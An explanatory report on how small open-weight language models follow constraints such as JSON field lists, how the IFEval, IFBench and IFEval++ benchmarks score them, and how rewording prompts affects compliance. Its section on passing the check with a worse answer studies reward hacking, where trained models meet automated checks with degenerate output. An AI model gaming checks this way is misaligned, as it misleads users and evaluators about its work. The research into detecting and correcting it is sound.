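# How reliably small open language models follow explicit constraints, and how prompts are tightened against drift

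## What it means for a small model to follow a constraint

Constraint following is a language model's ability to meet the explicit requirements, or constraints, that a prompt adds to its task. For example, a prompt may ask for a summary of a letter in under fifty words, or for a classification that uses one of four labels. Compliance is the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint in the prompt. It matters most when another program will read the output. If the model returns a sentence instead of a single word, a person can pick the word out, but a program built to read one word may stop or store the whole sentence.

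### Small open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. More than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *AI openness*. Most users choose an instruction-tuned version. Its developer first trained the model to predict large amounts of text, then trained it further on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it tends to answer a request rather than continue it with similar text.

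Published definitions of a small model set the upper limit anywhere from about 5 to 10 billion parameters, according to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), and some instead go by whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. "Small" here means about 10 billion parameters or fewer. Size matters because the parameters have to fit in memory. Google estimates that E2B, the smallest model in its open-weight Gemma 4 family, needs 11.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 2.9 GB at 4 bits, though this compression lowers quality somewhat. The family's 31-billion-parameter model needs 17.5 GB even at 4 bits. In tests reported on Google's *Gemma 4* page for developers, E2B produced 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on the main processor of a high-end Android phone and 8 per second on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

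People accept a weaker model for privacy, lower cost and independence from a network. Clinical notes are a typical case. According to *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), sending them to an outside service requires institutional review and contractual safeguards, while running a large model on the premises requires hardware that a dental school may not have. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run their own models, reports one member's calculation that 8 billion tokens cost $400 through the cheapest hosted service and $20 in electricity at home, not counting the price of the machine.

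Small models are weaker than large ones at following constraints, as well as in general ability. In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) describes building an Android word game around two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B. In his experience, a large hosted model almost always returns valid JSON when asked, but a small model given the same prompt often does not.

JSON is a plain-text format for records. A record is enclosed in braces and consists of field names, called keys, each followed by a value. If a quotation mark is missing or a stray word appears outside the braces, the software that reads JSON, called a parser, returns an error and no record. A schema formally describes the keys, types and allowed values that a record should have. An output has schema validity if it parses and matches the schema, even if its content is wrong.

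### Why a prompt cannot guarantee the result

Developers usually put constraints that should hold throughout a conversation in a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. The chat software joins the system prompt and the messages into one stream of tokens, with markers to show where each part begins, and the model receives only that stream, as a post in the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* explains. Earlier Gemma models had no system role, and Google told developers to put standing instructions inside the first user message.

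The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and the model computes again. A constraint is more text at the start, and it works by shifting those probabilities. No step in the loop compares the finished output with the constraint. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that inside a language model there are no "instructions" and no "data", only ever the "next token".

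Suppose a prompt requires the answer "yes" or "no", and the model gives those two tokens a combined probability of 97%. The remaining 3% goes to other openings, such as "Based" or "It". If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about three answers in a hundred will break the constraint. A developer can remove this randomness by setting the software to always take the most probable token. But for some inputs that token is a forbidden one, so the same failure occurs on every run.

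Better wording can raise compliance from 97% to 99.9%, but it cannot make compliance certain. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that prompting techniques give no formal guarantee about the structure of the output. Guaranteeing structure requires changing the generation loop, for example through constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema.

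### Verifiable constraints and constraints that need judgement

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, distinguishes instructions that a simple program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words", from those with an unclear standard, such as "write with a funny tone". Later work often calls these hard and soft constraints. Code can determine from the output whether a hard, or verifiable, constraint is met, but a soft constraint needs a human reader or a second language model to judge it.

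It is not always obvious which constraints code can check and which need a judge model. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark for longer documents, uses code to check that a text contains the word "cards" three to six times, but uses a judge model to check that a text includes Python code that computes reaction rates. A program could easily detect that some Python is present, but checking that it computes the right thing is harder.

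Code is the better checker for constraints it can verify. *VerIF* (2025) found code more accurate on hard constraints and a judge model more accurate on soft ones. The judge's errors can be large. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) scored responses to prompts with ten simple writing instructions each. By their checking programs, 21% of the responses satisfied all ten. With GPT-4o, a large hosted model, as judge, the figure was 66%. A compliance figure for a verifiable constraint is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how compliance was checked.

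### Restricted field lists

A restricted field list is an instruction that names the only keys a record may contain, or the only values a field may take. Many prompts for extracting data do both. The following invented example is for a town council that wants to sort messages from residents:

```
Extract a record from the resident's message.
Return one JSON object and nothing else.
Use exactly these keys: street, problem, reported_before.
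"problem" must be one of: pothole, streetlight, rubbish, other.
"reported_before" must be one of: yes, no.
```

Message: The street lamp on Mill Lane is out again.
I told you about it in March.
```

The third line restricts the keys, and the two lines after it restrict the values of two fields. The value of `street` is free, since no one could list every answer in advance. A compliant and correct output is:

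```
{"street": "Mill Lane", "problem": "streetlight", "reported_before": "yes"}
```

Four other outputs go wrong in different ways.

| Failure | Output | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose around the JSON | `Sure! Here is the record: {"street": "Mill Lane", "problem": "streetlight", "reported_before": "yes"}` | The parser |
| Misspelled key | `{"street": "Mill Lane", "problem": "streetlight", "reportedBefore": "yes"}` | A check of the keys |
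| Invented value | `{"street": "Mill Lane", "problem": "broken lamp", "reported_before": "yes"}` | A check of the values |
| Valid but wrong value | `{"street": "Mill Lane", "problem": "pothole", "reported_before": "yes"}` | Comparison with the message |

Prose around the JSON is the easiest failure to notice and often the easiest to fix, because the output still contains a correct record that a few lines of code can extract. The misspelled key does more damage if nobody checks for it, because a program that looks up `reported_before` finds nothing and may file the complaint as a new one. Most people would accept "broken lamp" as a description of the problem, but the council's count of streetlight faults will not include it.

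The record that labels a broken lamp `pothole` passes every automatic check. It parses, has the right keys and takes its value from the list, so any measure of schema validity counts it as a success, even though the council sends the wrong crew. Code can verify the constraint that the value comes from the list, but choosing the right value is part of the task, and code can score that only where someone has already written down the correct answers.

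Small models do fail in these ways. In Oliveira's game, the models translated JSON keys, returning "dicas" for "hints", and offered the seven-letter "ventana" when the prompt required a five-letter word. In most early calls, they also wrapped their JSON in a markdown code fence, the backticks that set off code. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports an extreme case. When instructed to answer school mathematics problems with a two-key JSON object, Gemma 2 9B fenced the object every time. None of its 1,319 outputs parsed, although the answers inside could be correct.

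### Drift

Drift is output that departs from what the prompt allowed. A model can break the format, for example by writing thirty clean records and then giving the next as a sentence. It can depart from the allowed list, changing `streetlight` to `street lighting` partway through a batch. It can also go off topic and add advice on how to claim compensation from the council. It can stop following standing instructions, as when a system prompt requires replies in Portuguese and the first replies comply, but English appears after some further exchanges.

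Some of this can happen in the first output, but the last form depends on accumulated text. Each new token depends on everything before it, so as the conversation grows, the original instruction makes up a smaller share of what shapes the output, and the conversation, including any earlier lapses, makes up more. On a phone there may also be a harder limit. Oliveira saw quality decline after about three generations in one session with Qwen3 0.6B and after five to seven with Gemma 4 E2B. He conjectures that the cause is a working memory of typically 4,096 tokens, in which new text displaces old. These are impressions from about fifteen sessions of manual testing, with no controlled comparison.

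A test must cover more than the final reply to detect this kind of drift. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, uses a judge model to check each constraint still in force separately at every turn.

### How failures compound

A record is usable only if it meets all of its constraints. If failures are independent, the probability that a model meets all n constraints is the product of the probabilities that it meets each one, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. A model that meets each of three constraints 90% of the time therefore meets all three in 72.9% of its outputs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). With ten such constraints, the figure falls to 34.9%. For 99% of records to pass three constraints, the model needs to meet each one about 99.7% of the time.

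The same outputs thus score 90% for the average constraint and 72.9% for the whole prompt, and papers name these scores inconsistently. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, use "instruction-level accuracy" for the share of responses that meet every constraint, while Harada and colleagues use it for the average over single constraints.

Failures on different constraints may not be independent. If a model meets each of three constraints in 90% of outputs, it meets all three in 90% of outputs when the failures always occur together, and in 70% when they never overlap. A code fence pushes the rate towards the upper end, because that one mistake makes every field fail at once.

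Harada and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 216 writing tasks, attaching one to ten mutually compatible instructions to each. A program could check every instruction, such as a number of bullet points or a list of forbidden words. Newer models would probably score higher, but how scores fell as instructions were added is still instructive.

| Share of responses that met all instructions | 1 instruction | 3 | 5 | 10 |
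|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 36% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 62% | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (large, hosted) | 95% | 88% | 72% | 48% |

Gemma 2 2B followed a single instruction 80% of the time, which would predict a 51% chance of following three together (0.8 cubed). It followed all three only 36% of the time, because each instruction became harder to follow alongside others. In prompts with three instructions, the model followed the average instruction 71% of the time, and 0.71 cubed is 0.36. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such drop at three instructions, but at ten its average had fallen to 72%. Across six models, multiplying success rates measured one instruction at a time gave predictions for five instructions that were off by 21 percentage points on average. Multiplying rates measured with all five present reduced the error to 4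 points. Multiplication therefore predicts the combined success rate reasonably well if the developer tests each constraint inside the full prompt.

A record with fewer fields has fewer chances to fail. Oliveira cut his game's records from five fields to two and reports that this roughly doubled the success rate. Under the simple formula, that implies each field had been failing about one time in five.

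Even a low failure rate produces many bad records in a large batch. At 2% per record, 10,000 records contain about 200 bad ones. If the 2% applies to each of three fields separately, and the failures are independent, the number of bad records rises to about 590. A short trial will probably miss the problem, because at 2% per record, a developer who tries a prompt on 20 records has a two-in-three chance of seeing no failure. The program can detect records that fail to parse and run them again. But if a record contains `pothole` where the resident wrote about a lamp, someone has to compare records with messages to find it, because nothing in the output shows which records are wrong.

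## How IFEval and IFBench score a response

Developers usually report how well a model follows constraints as a score on IFEval or IFBench. Both benchmarks add verifiable constraints to ordinary requests and run a short program on each response to check whether it meets them. This makes the tests inexpensive and repeatable. However, the programs check only the constraints, so a useless response can get a perfect score.

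### The 25 constraint types in IFEval

IFEval has 541 prompts. Each contains one to three constraints from 25 types, and each type has its own checking program. Most types have blanks for details such as a word limit or a keyword.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Use exactly N bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | Leave out the listed words |
| Length | 4 | Answer with at most N words |
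| Letter case | 3 | Use capital letters only |
| Content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Combination | 2 | Give two responses, separated by six asterisks |
| Language | 1 | Answer entirely in one named language |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding randomly chosen constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". Random constraints can conflict, as when a prompt asks for five paragraphs in under 20 words, so the researchers used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. A model then rephrased each prompt so that a high score would not depend on one familiar phrasing, and the researchers checked and edited the results by hand. Each finished prompt still has only one wording, a limitation that the later benchmark IFEval++ addresses.

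### Strict and loose scores

The strict score comes from running the checking program on the response exactly as the model wrote it. A response can therefore fail over a harmless detail. If a prompt requires the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent a match.

The loose score allows for such details through three edits: deleting the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. Applying none, some or all of these gives eight versions of the response (2 × 2 × 2). A constraint counts as met if at least one of the eight versions passes the strict check.

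IFEval and IFBench results can be totalled in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. Prompt-level accuracy, or compliance, is the share of responses that meet every constraint in their prompt.

Suppose a prompt asks for a notice about a broken street lamp, with exactly two bullet points, no commas, and the closing phrase "Report faults online." A model returns this invented response:

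```
Sure, here is the notice:
* The street lamp on Mill Lane is out.
* An engineer will repair it on Friday.
**Report faults online.**
```

Under the strict check, only the bullet-point constraint passes. The comma after "Sure" breaks the second constraint, and the asterisks around the last line break the third. Under the loose check, all three pass because deleting the first line removes the comma and deleting the asterisks fixes the closing phrase.

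| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level | 33% (1 of 3) | 100% (3 of 3) |
| Prompt-level | 0% | 100% |

No single version of this response meets all three constraints, because deleting the asterisks also deletes the bullet marks. The response still passes under the loose score, because each constraint can be met by a different version.

The loose score is reasonable for text that people will read, but too lenient for output that a program will read. If a model writes "Here is the record:" on a line above a JSON object, the loose check deletes that line and passes the response, while a parser rejects it. A JSON object inside a code fence also passes, since the fence occupies the first and last lines. Zhou and colleagues warn of false passes because a response that exceeds a word limit may meet it once its first line is removed. For machine-read output, prompt-level strict accuracy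 is the most informative of the four scores.

The choice of score can change a model's result considerably. In the original 2023 tests, the four scores ranged from 77% to 85% for GPT-4, a large hosted model, and from 43% to 59% for PaLM 2 S, a much weaker Google model. It is therefore hard to compare IFEval results without knowing which score each one uses.

### What IFEval leaves out

Only two of the 25 types resemble a restricted field list. One requires the entire output to be JSON, and the other requires the model to answer with one of several given options. No type specifies which keys a record may contain or which values a field may take.

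In the town council example, IFEval could check the instruction to return one JSON object and nothing else, but it has no check for the three keys or the two lists of allowed values. A record with five invented keys would pass, as would an empty object, `{}`. One of the benchmark's own prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the keys Name, Location and Year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a response that names the wrong builder can still get full marks.

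### IFBench

By 2025, IFEval was so easy that it no longer separated good models from weaker ones, and some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to the benchmark, learning its 25 constraint types but not how to follow constraints in general. Developers could easily cause this by training models on those constraint types. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-4 340B, a large model, describes making training data by combining requests with constraints from IFEval's list.

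IFBench tests models on 58 constraints. Most of its 300 prompts combine one or two of these with previously unreleased requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The constraints cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, formats and copying, along with some self-contained tasks. Many are deliberately difficult, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or writing two statements for every question. When the benchmark came out, leading hosted models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

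IFBench covers slightly more of what a restricted field list requires than IFEval does. One constraint requires the model to choose one of several options without explanation, another requires a template with three labelled parts, and three tasks require tables with five named columns. The model invents the data in these tasks, so they do not test whether it can take the right value from a message and put it in the right field.

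### Scores of current small models

The table gives scores that developers published for their own models. The Qwen scores come from Qwen's model card and the Gemma scores from Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Liquid AI, which develops small models for phones and laptops, published the first LFM score in its model card for the 1.2B model and the second in *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026).

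| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86.2% | 47.3% | 39 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | not given | 59.2% | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8% | 59.2% | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 64.5% | 27 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 94.6% | 38.0% | 57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.7% | 44.0% | 53 |
| Gemma 4 12B (above the limit for "small") | 97.2% | 74.0% | 23 |

The IFEval figure for LFM2.5-1.2B is the average of all four scores. Qwen and Google do not say which variant they used. Google ran Gemma in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3.5 models do this by default.

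The available figures for two other families come from sites that collect results. Wizwand's *Other on IFEval* lists 84.7% for OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and 70.1% for the 8B reasoning version of Mistral's Ministral 3. Design for Online's *Ministral 3 8B* gives 29.1% on IFBench, citing the testing company Artificial Analysis. These figures may not be comparable with the developers' own. Wizwand lists Qwen3.5-9B at 89.8% on IFEval, 1.7 points below Qwen's figure. Alibaba released the first open-weight Qwen4 model, with 35 billion parameters, on 4 December 2026, and smaller versions are still to come, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026).

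The two tests rank the models differently. Both small Gemma models beat both Qwen models on IFEval, but trail them by at least 15 points on IFBench. Going from Gemma 4 E4B to the larger 12B model adds half a point on IFEval and 30 points on IFBench. Among older models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, the four that Liquid's card compares with Liquid's own model score from 52% (Llama 3.2 1B) to 80% (Granite 4.0 1B) on IFEval, but all score between 16% and 21% on IFBench.

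The difference between the two scores reflects IFBench's greater difficulty as well as any overfitting. A model trained on neither benchmark's constraints would probably still avoid commas more reliably than it would use only words of prime length. Small differences between IFBench scores also mean little, because with 300 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

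IFBench scores also depend on the test settings. When Liquid tested its competitors' models, Qwen3.5-4B scored 48.4%, against the 59.2% Qwen had published, and Gemma 4 E4B scored 39.2%, against Google's 44.0%. Liquid has an interest in the comparison, but Artificial Analysis also put Qwen3.5-4B below Qwen's figure, at 52%, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)*. With reasoning off, the score was 33.3%, according to the site's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)*. A developer who turns off reasoning to save time on a phone should therefore not expect the score on the model card.

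Google's and Qwen's tables don't have separate scores for quantized models, the compressed versions that many people run on their own hardware. Liquid's public testing system tests each compressed version separately. The system makes five attempts at each of the 300 prompts and publishes prompt-level loose accuracy, according to Liquid AI's *IFBench*.

A good IFBench score does not guarantee good structured output either. Liquid also ran IFStruct, its own test of structured output, on the same models. Qwen3.5-4B scored 36.3%, while Gemma 4 E4B, which did worse on IFBench, scored 76.7%. In this case, IFBench would mislead someone choosing a model to fill in records.

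### Training on automatically checked constraints

A program that checks constraints can also help train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used this method to see whether models could learn to follow constraints more generally. They wrote 29 new constraints for training and added IFEval's 25. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, with 16 responses to each, and a run took about a day on eight GPUs.

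| Model | IFEval before → after | IFBench before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81% → 92% | 25% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75% → 89% | 31% → 46% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 62% → 75% | 17% → 45% |

The IFEval gains are unsurprising, since the training included its constraints. The IFBench gains are better evidence of a general skill, although a few of the test constraints overlap with the training constraints. Both lists include placing a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and the training list's ban on repeating any word resembles a test constraint that limits repetition. These overlaps probably contribute to the IFBench gains, but so few are unlikely to account for an improvement of 15 to 28 points.

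Models scored higher on both benchmarks after training on prompts with up to five or six constraints, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. They scored lower when the numbers in the training and test constraints came from different ranges, for example when training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. This drop is more direct evidence of overfitting than the difference between IFEval and IFBench scores, because the constraint stays the same and only the number changes. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as matching it, and often better.

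The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Both methods started from the same version of Tülu 3 8B and used the same prompts and checking programs. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 90% on IFEval, and the one trained with DPO scored 80%. On IFBench the difference was much smaller, 31% against 29%.

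Training can also help with structured output. In *Add IFStruct v1.0 evaluation result for LiquidAI/LFM2.5-350M*, SaylorTwift relays Liquid's result that a 350-million-parameter model rose from 21.1% to 44.9% on IFStruct after reinforcement learning aimed at that test, though it still failed more than half the time.

IFBench has a second version in which the model first answers the request and then rewrites its answer to meet the constraint. After training on the ordinary version, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 46% when it had to do both at once and 72% when it rewrote an existing answer. This suggests that separating the task from the constraint can help, but the benefit did not hold for a model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which scored slightly lower when rewriting (50%) than when doing both at once (56%).

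### Passing the check with a worse answer

Training on a checking program's score can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem.

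Milder versions of this were common. After training, Tülu 3 8B fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge dropped by only one or two points. The researchers then added a second reward from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30%, erasing most of the gain from training.

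Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured prompt-level loose accuracy on IFBench and had judge models rate how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. Among large current models, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation rated 9.33 when it received a request alone. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check and got a rating of 2.

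The small models they trained learned similar shortcuts. One prompt was to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The original Qwen3-1.7B gave a short explanation that met the limit. After training on the checker's score alone, the model responded with only the word "config", which also met the limit. In data extraction, a comparable shortcut would be to label every complaint `other`, which is always an allowed value but usually wrong.

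Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and response y:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the checking program measures. The second is how likely the response would be if the prompt contained only the request. Training on the checker's score leaves out the second factor. For "config", the first factor is high but the second is low, because "config" is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

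To correct this, the researchers also rewarded likely responses. They measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token that the original model, before the training, assigned to the response given only the request. When they rewarded this number directly, Qwen3-1.7B learned a new shortcut, which was to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

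Their method, CALIF, instead rewards responses whose likelihood falls within a range. For each training prompt, the original model writes one response with the constraints and one without. The likelihoods of these two responses, both computed from the request alone, set the lower and upper limits of the range.

| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | The checker's score |
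| Within the range | The checker's score, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above the upper limit | Zero |

The lower limit favors responses that fit the request at least as well as the original model's constrained answer. The upper limit removes the incentive to write repetitive text. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, no response gets a bonus, and responses above the unconstrained answer's likelihood still get zero. The method needs no judge model, and the original model is usually already in memory during this kind of training.

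The researchers tested CALIF on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and on Tülu 3 8B. These are the averages over the five settings:

| Training | IFBench (prompt-level loose) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Checker's score alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept answer quality at its original level but achieved less than half the gain in compliance. A simpler way to limit reward hacking, penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior, did worse. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the IFBench score only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8%.

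The quality ratings probably overstate the harm somewhat, because the judges rated each response as an answer to the request without its constraint. A constraint that forces strange writing therefore lowers the rating of even the best possible response. But this cannot explain answers like "config". Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraint before training on the checker's score, so the drop on those prompts was not a result of newly meeting the constraint.

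On three other benchmarks, where judge models assess a wider range of requirements, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and training on the checker's score alone did so in 14. But in formatting, the category closest to the training constraints, training on the checker's score alone beat CALIF in four of the five settings, by up to 4.3 points for Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

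## How compliance changes when the prompt is reworded or lengthened

Developers who want better compliance usually start by rewording an instruction that the model has ignored or adding another one. Either edit can make the model stop following an instruction it followed before. IFEval cannot detect this because it has only one wording for each prompt, so researchers have built tests that keep the requirement the same, or nearly the same, and change the text around it.

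### Ten versions of each prompt

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval into a benchmark called IFEval++. The original has 541 prompts, one of which asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. For each prompt, a language model wrote nine "cousin prompts", three with each of three methods, so every test case has ten versions including the original.

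| Method | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Only the wording | The same request in other words, still with at least 400 words |
| Added distractor | The prompt gains a compatible requirement, which does not count towards the score | The post must also be plain text, with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed constraint or task | The details of the constraint, or the task if the constraint has no details to change | Around 450 words instead of at least 400 |

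Another language model filtered out flawed prompts, using the checking programs' code as a guide. When the researchers gave it 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 2,997. They also repaired some of IFEval's own prompts. One asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but its checking program required fewer than six.

The benchmark's measure, reliable@k, counts a test case as a success only if the model passes all k versions:

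reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + passed(y₂) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise

Here yⱼ is the response to version j, and passed(yⱼ) is 1 if that response meets every scored constraint under IFEval's strict check. The average over all test cases is the share of cases in which the model passed every version. With k = 1, only the original prompt counts, so the measure equals ordinary IFEval accuracy.

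Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 26 of them open-weight. They set the software to always take the most probable token, so differences in results between versions of a prompt come from changes to the prompt, not random sampling. The last column of the table is calculated by raising the accuracy on the original prompts to the tenth power, which is how often a model would pass all ten versions if its failures were independent.

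| Model | Original prompt | All ten versions | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 34.8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B (large) | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (large) | 92.1% | 71.0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 (large, hosted) | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |

Qwen3-0.6B lost 62% of its score, the largest relative drop of any model, and GPT-5 lost 18%, the smallest. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th among the open-weight models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten versions. It scored below Qwen3-8B on the original prompts but above it on all ten versions, so someone choosing between the two by IFEval accuracy alone would have picked the less consistent model.

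### Failures cluster on certain prompts

Every model passed all ten versions of a case more often than it would have if its failures were independent. Qwen3-0.6B did so in about 120 of the 541 cases, where independent failures would have left two or three. Its failures therefore cluster in some cases, while others are easy for it in any version. The calculation assumes that the new versions are as easy on average as the originals. If they are somewhat harder, the clustering is even stronger.

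If a model has followed a prompt through several rewordings, it will probably follow the next one too, but a single success is much weaker evidence of this. Qwen3-0.6B passed about 314 of the original prompts, but for about 194 of those it failed at least one of the nine other versions.

Repeating the same prompt misses some of these failures. Dong and colleagues also gave four models each original prompt ten times, with random sampling. Qwen3-8B passed all ten attempts for 71.0% of prompts, compared with 58.8% for the ten different versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. A developer who tests one wording ten times will therefore tend to overestimate how well the model will handle ten users who word the same request differently.

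Rephrasing did the least damage. The next table combines the original prompt with the three versions from one method at a time.

| Share of cases with all four versions passed | Rephrasing | Added distractor | Changed constraint or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 (large, hosted) | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |

The distractor result is the most relevant to tightening a prompt. The added requirement was compatible with the others and was not scored, yet it caused models to break constraints they had met before. A line added to fix one fault in a data-extraction prompt can do the same, so developers should rerun all their old tests after each addition.

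Changing the prompt reduced compliance far more for some constraints than for others. Dong and colleagues break the results down by constraint for six large models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. When asked to put the entire output in JSON, these models complied 92.5% of the time on average, but they complied with all ten versions of the prompt in only 56.8% of cases. When they had to choose from a few given answers, the figures were 97.3% and 86.7%. IFEval has few prompts of either type (17 for JSON), so these percentages are rough. Still, GPT-5 failed at least one version in 8 of the 17 JSON cases.

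### Changing only a number

Before building the benchmark, Dong and colleagues ran a pilot experiment on word limits. They turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and filled in "at least", "at most" or "around", followed by a number from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. This gave 10,944 prompts, which they ran on Qwen3-8B.

Compliance rose and fell as the number in the constraint changed. Going from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, even though any response that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. "Around" was the hardest of the three relations to satisfy, and compliance with it varied the most. The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable in the same way.

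Changing the number in an "at most" limit alters the probability of every later token, so the model writes a different response, which may happen to be too long. Any edit to a prompt, including one that relaxes a requirement, can presumably have the same effect. The difficulty of the task cannot explain the instability with "at most".

### Three ways to reduce the losses

Dong and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, they predicted which prompts a model would follow, so that software could choose a better version before the model generated anything. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen successful prompt above a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

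| Prediction method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is, from 0 to 9 | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Measuring how predictable the model finds the prompt's text | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.757 | 0.759 |

Asking a small model whether it will comply is therefore almost useless. The classifier predicts compliance better, which suggests that the activations contain some information about success before the model writes its first word. But the classifier still makes many mistakes, and it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples.

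As another remedy, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,600 new cousin prompts, paired with responses from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks. Its score on all ten versions rose from 34.8% to more than 45%. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, lowered the score slightly. The new prompts came from the same 541 IFEval cases as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so much of the gain may be specific to those cases.

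The most effective remedy was rejection sampling, in which the software generates several responses and keeps one that passes a check. With three responses to each version, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat the 71.0% that Llama 3.3 70B scored with a single response. The gains levelled off at about 12 responses.

This result depends on a reliable check. Dong and colleagues selected responses with the same kind of program that scored them, so a version counted as passed if any of its responses complied. A developer can write such a program to check JSON syntax, keys and allowed values, but not to catch a value that is allowed but wrong, such as `pothole` for a broken lamp.

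A system prompt describing the model as highly skilled and experienced in following instructions brought no improvement over the default. System prompts that described the user, for example as a finance manager interested in inventory accounting, lowered the score on all ten versions by up to 8.2%. The finance manager prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score considerably but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

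### One requirement in several wordings

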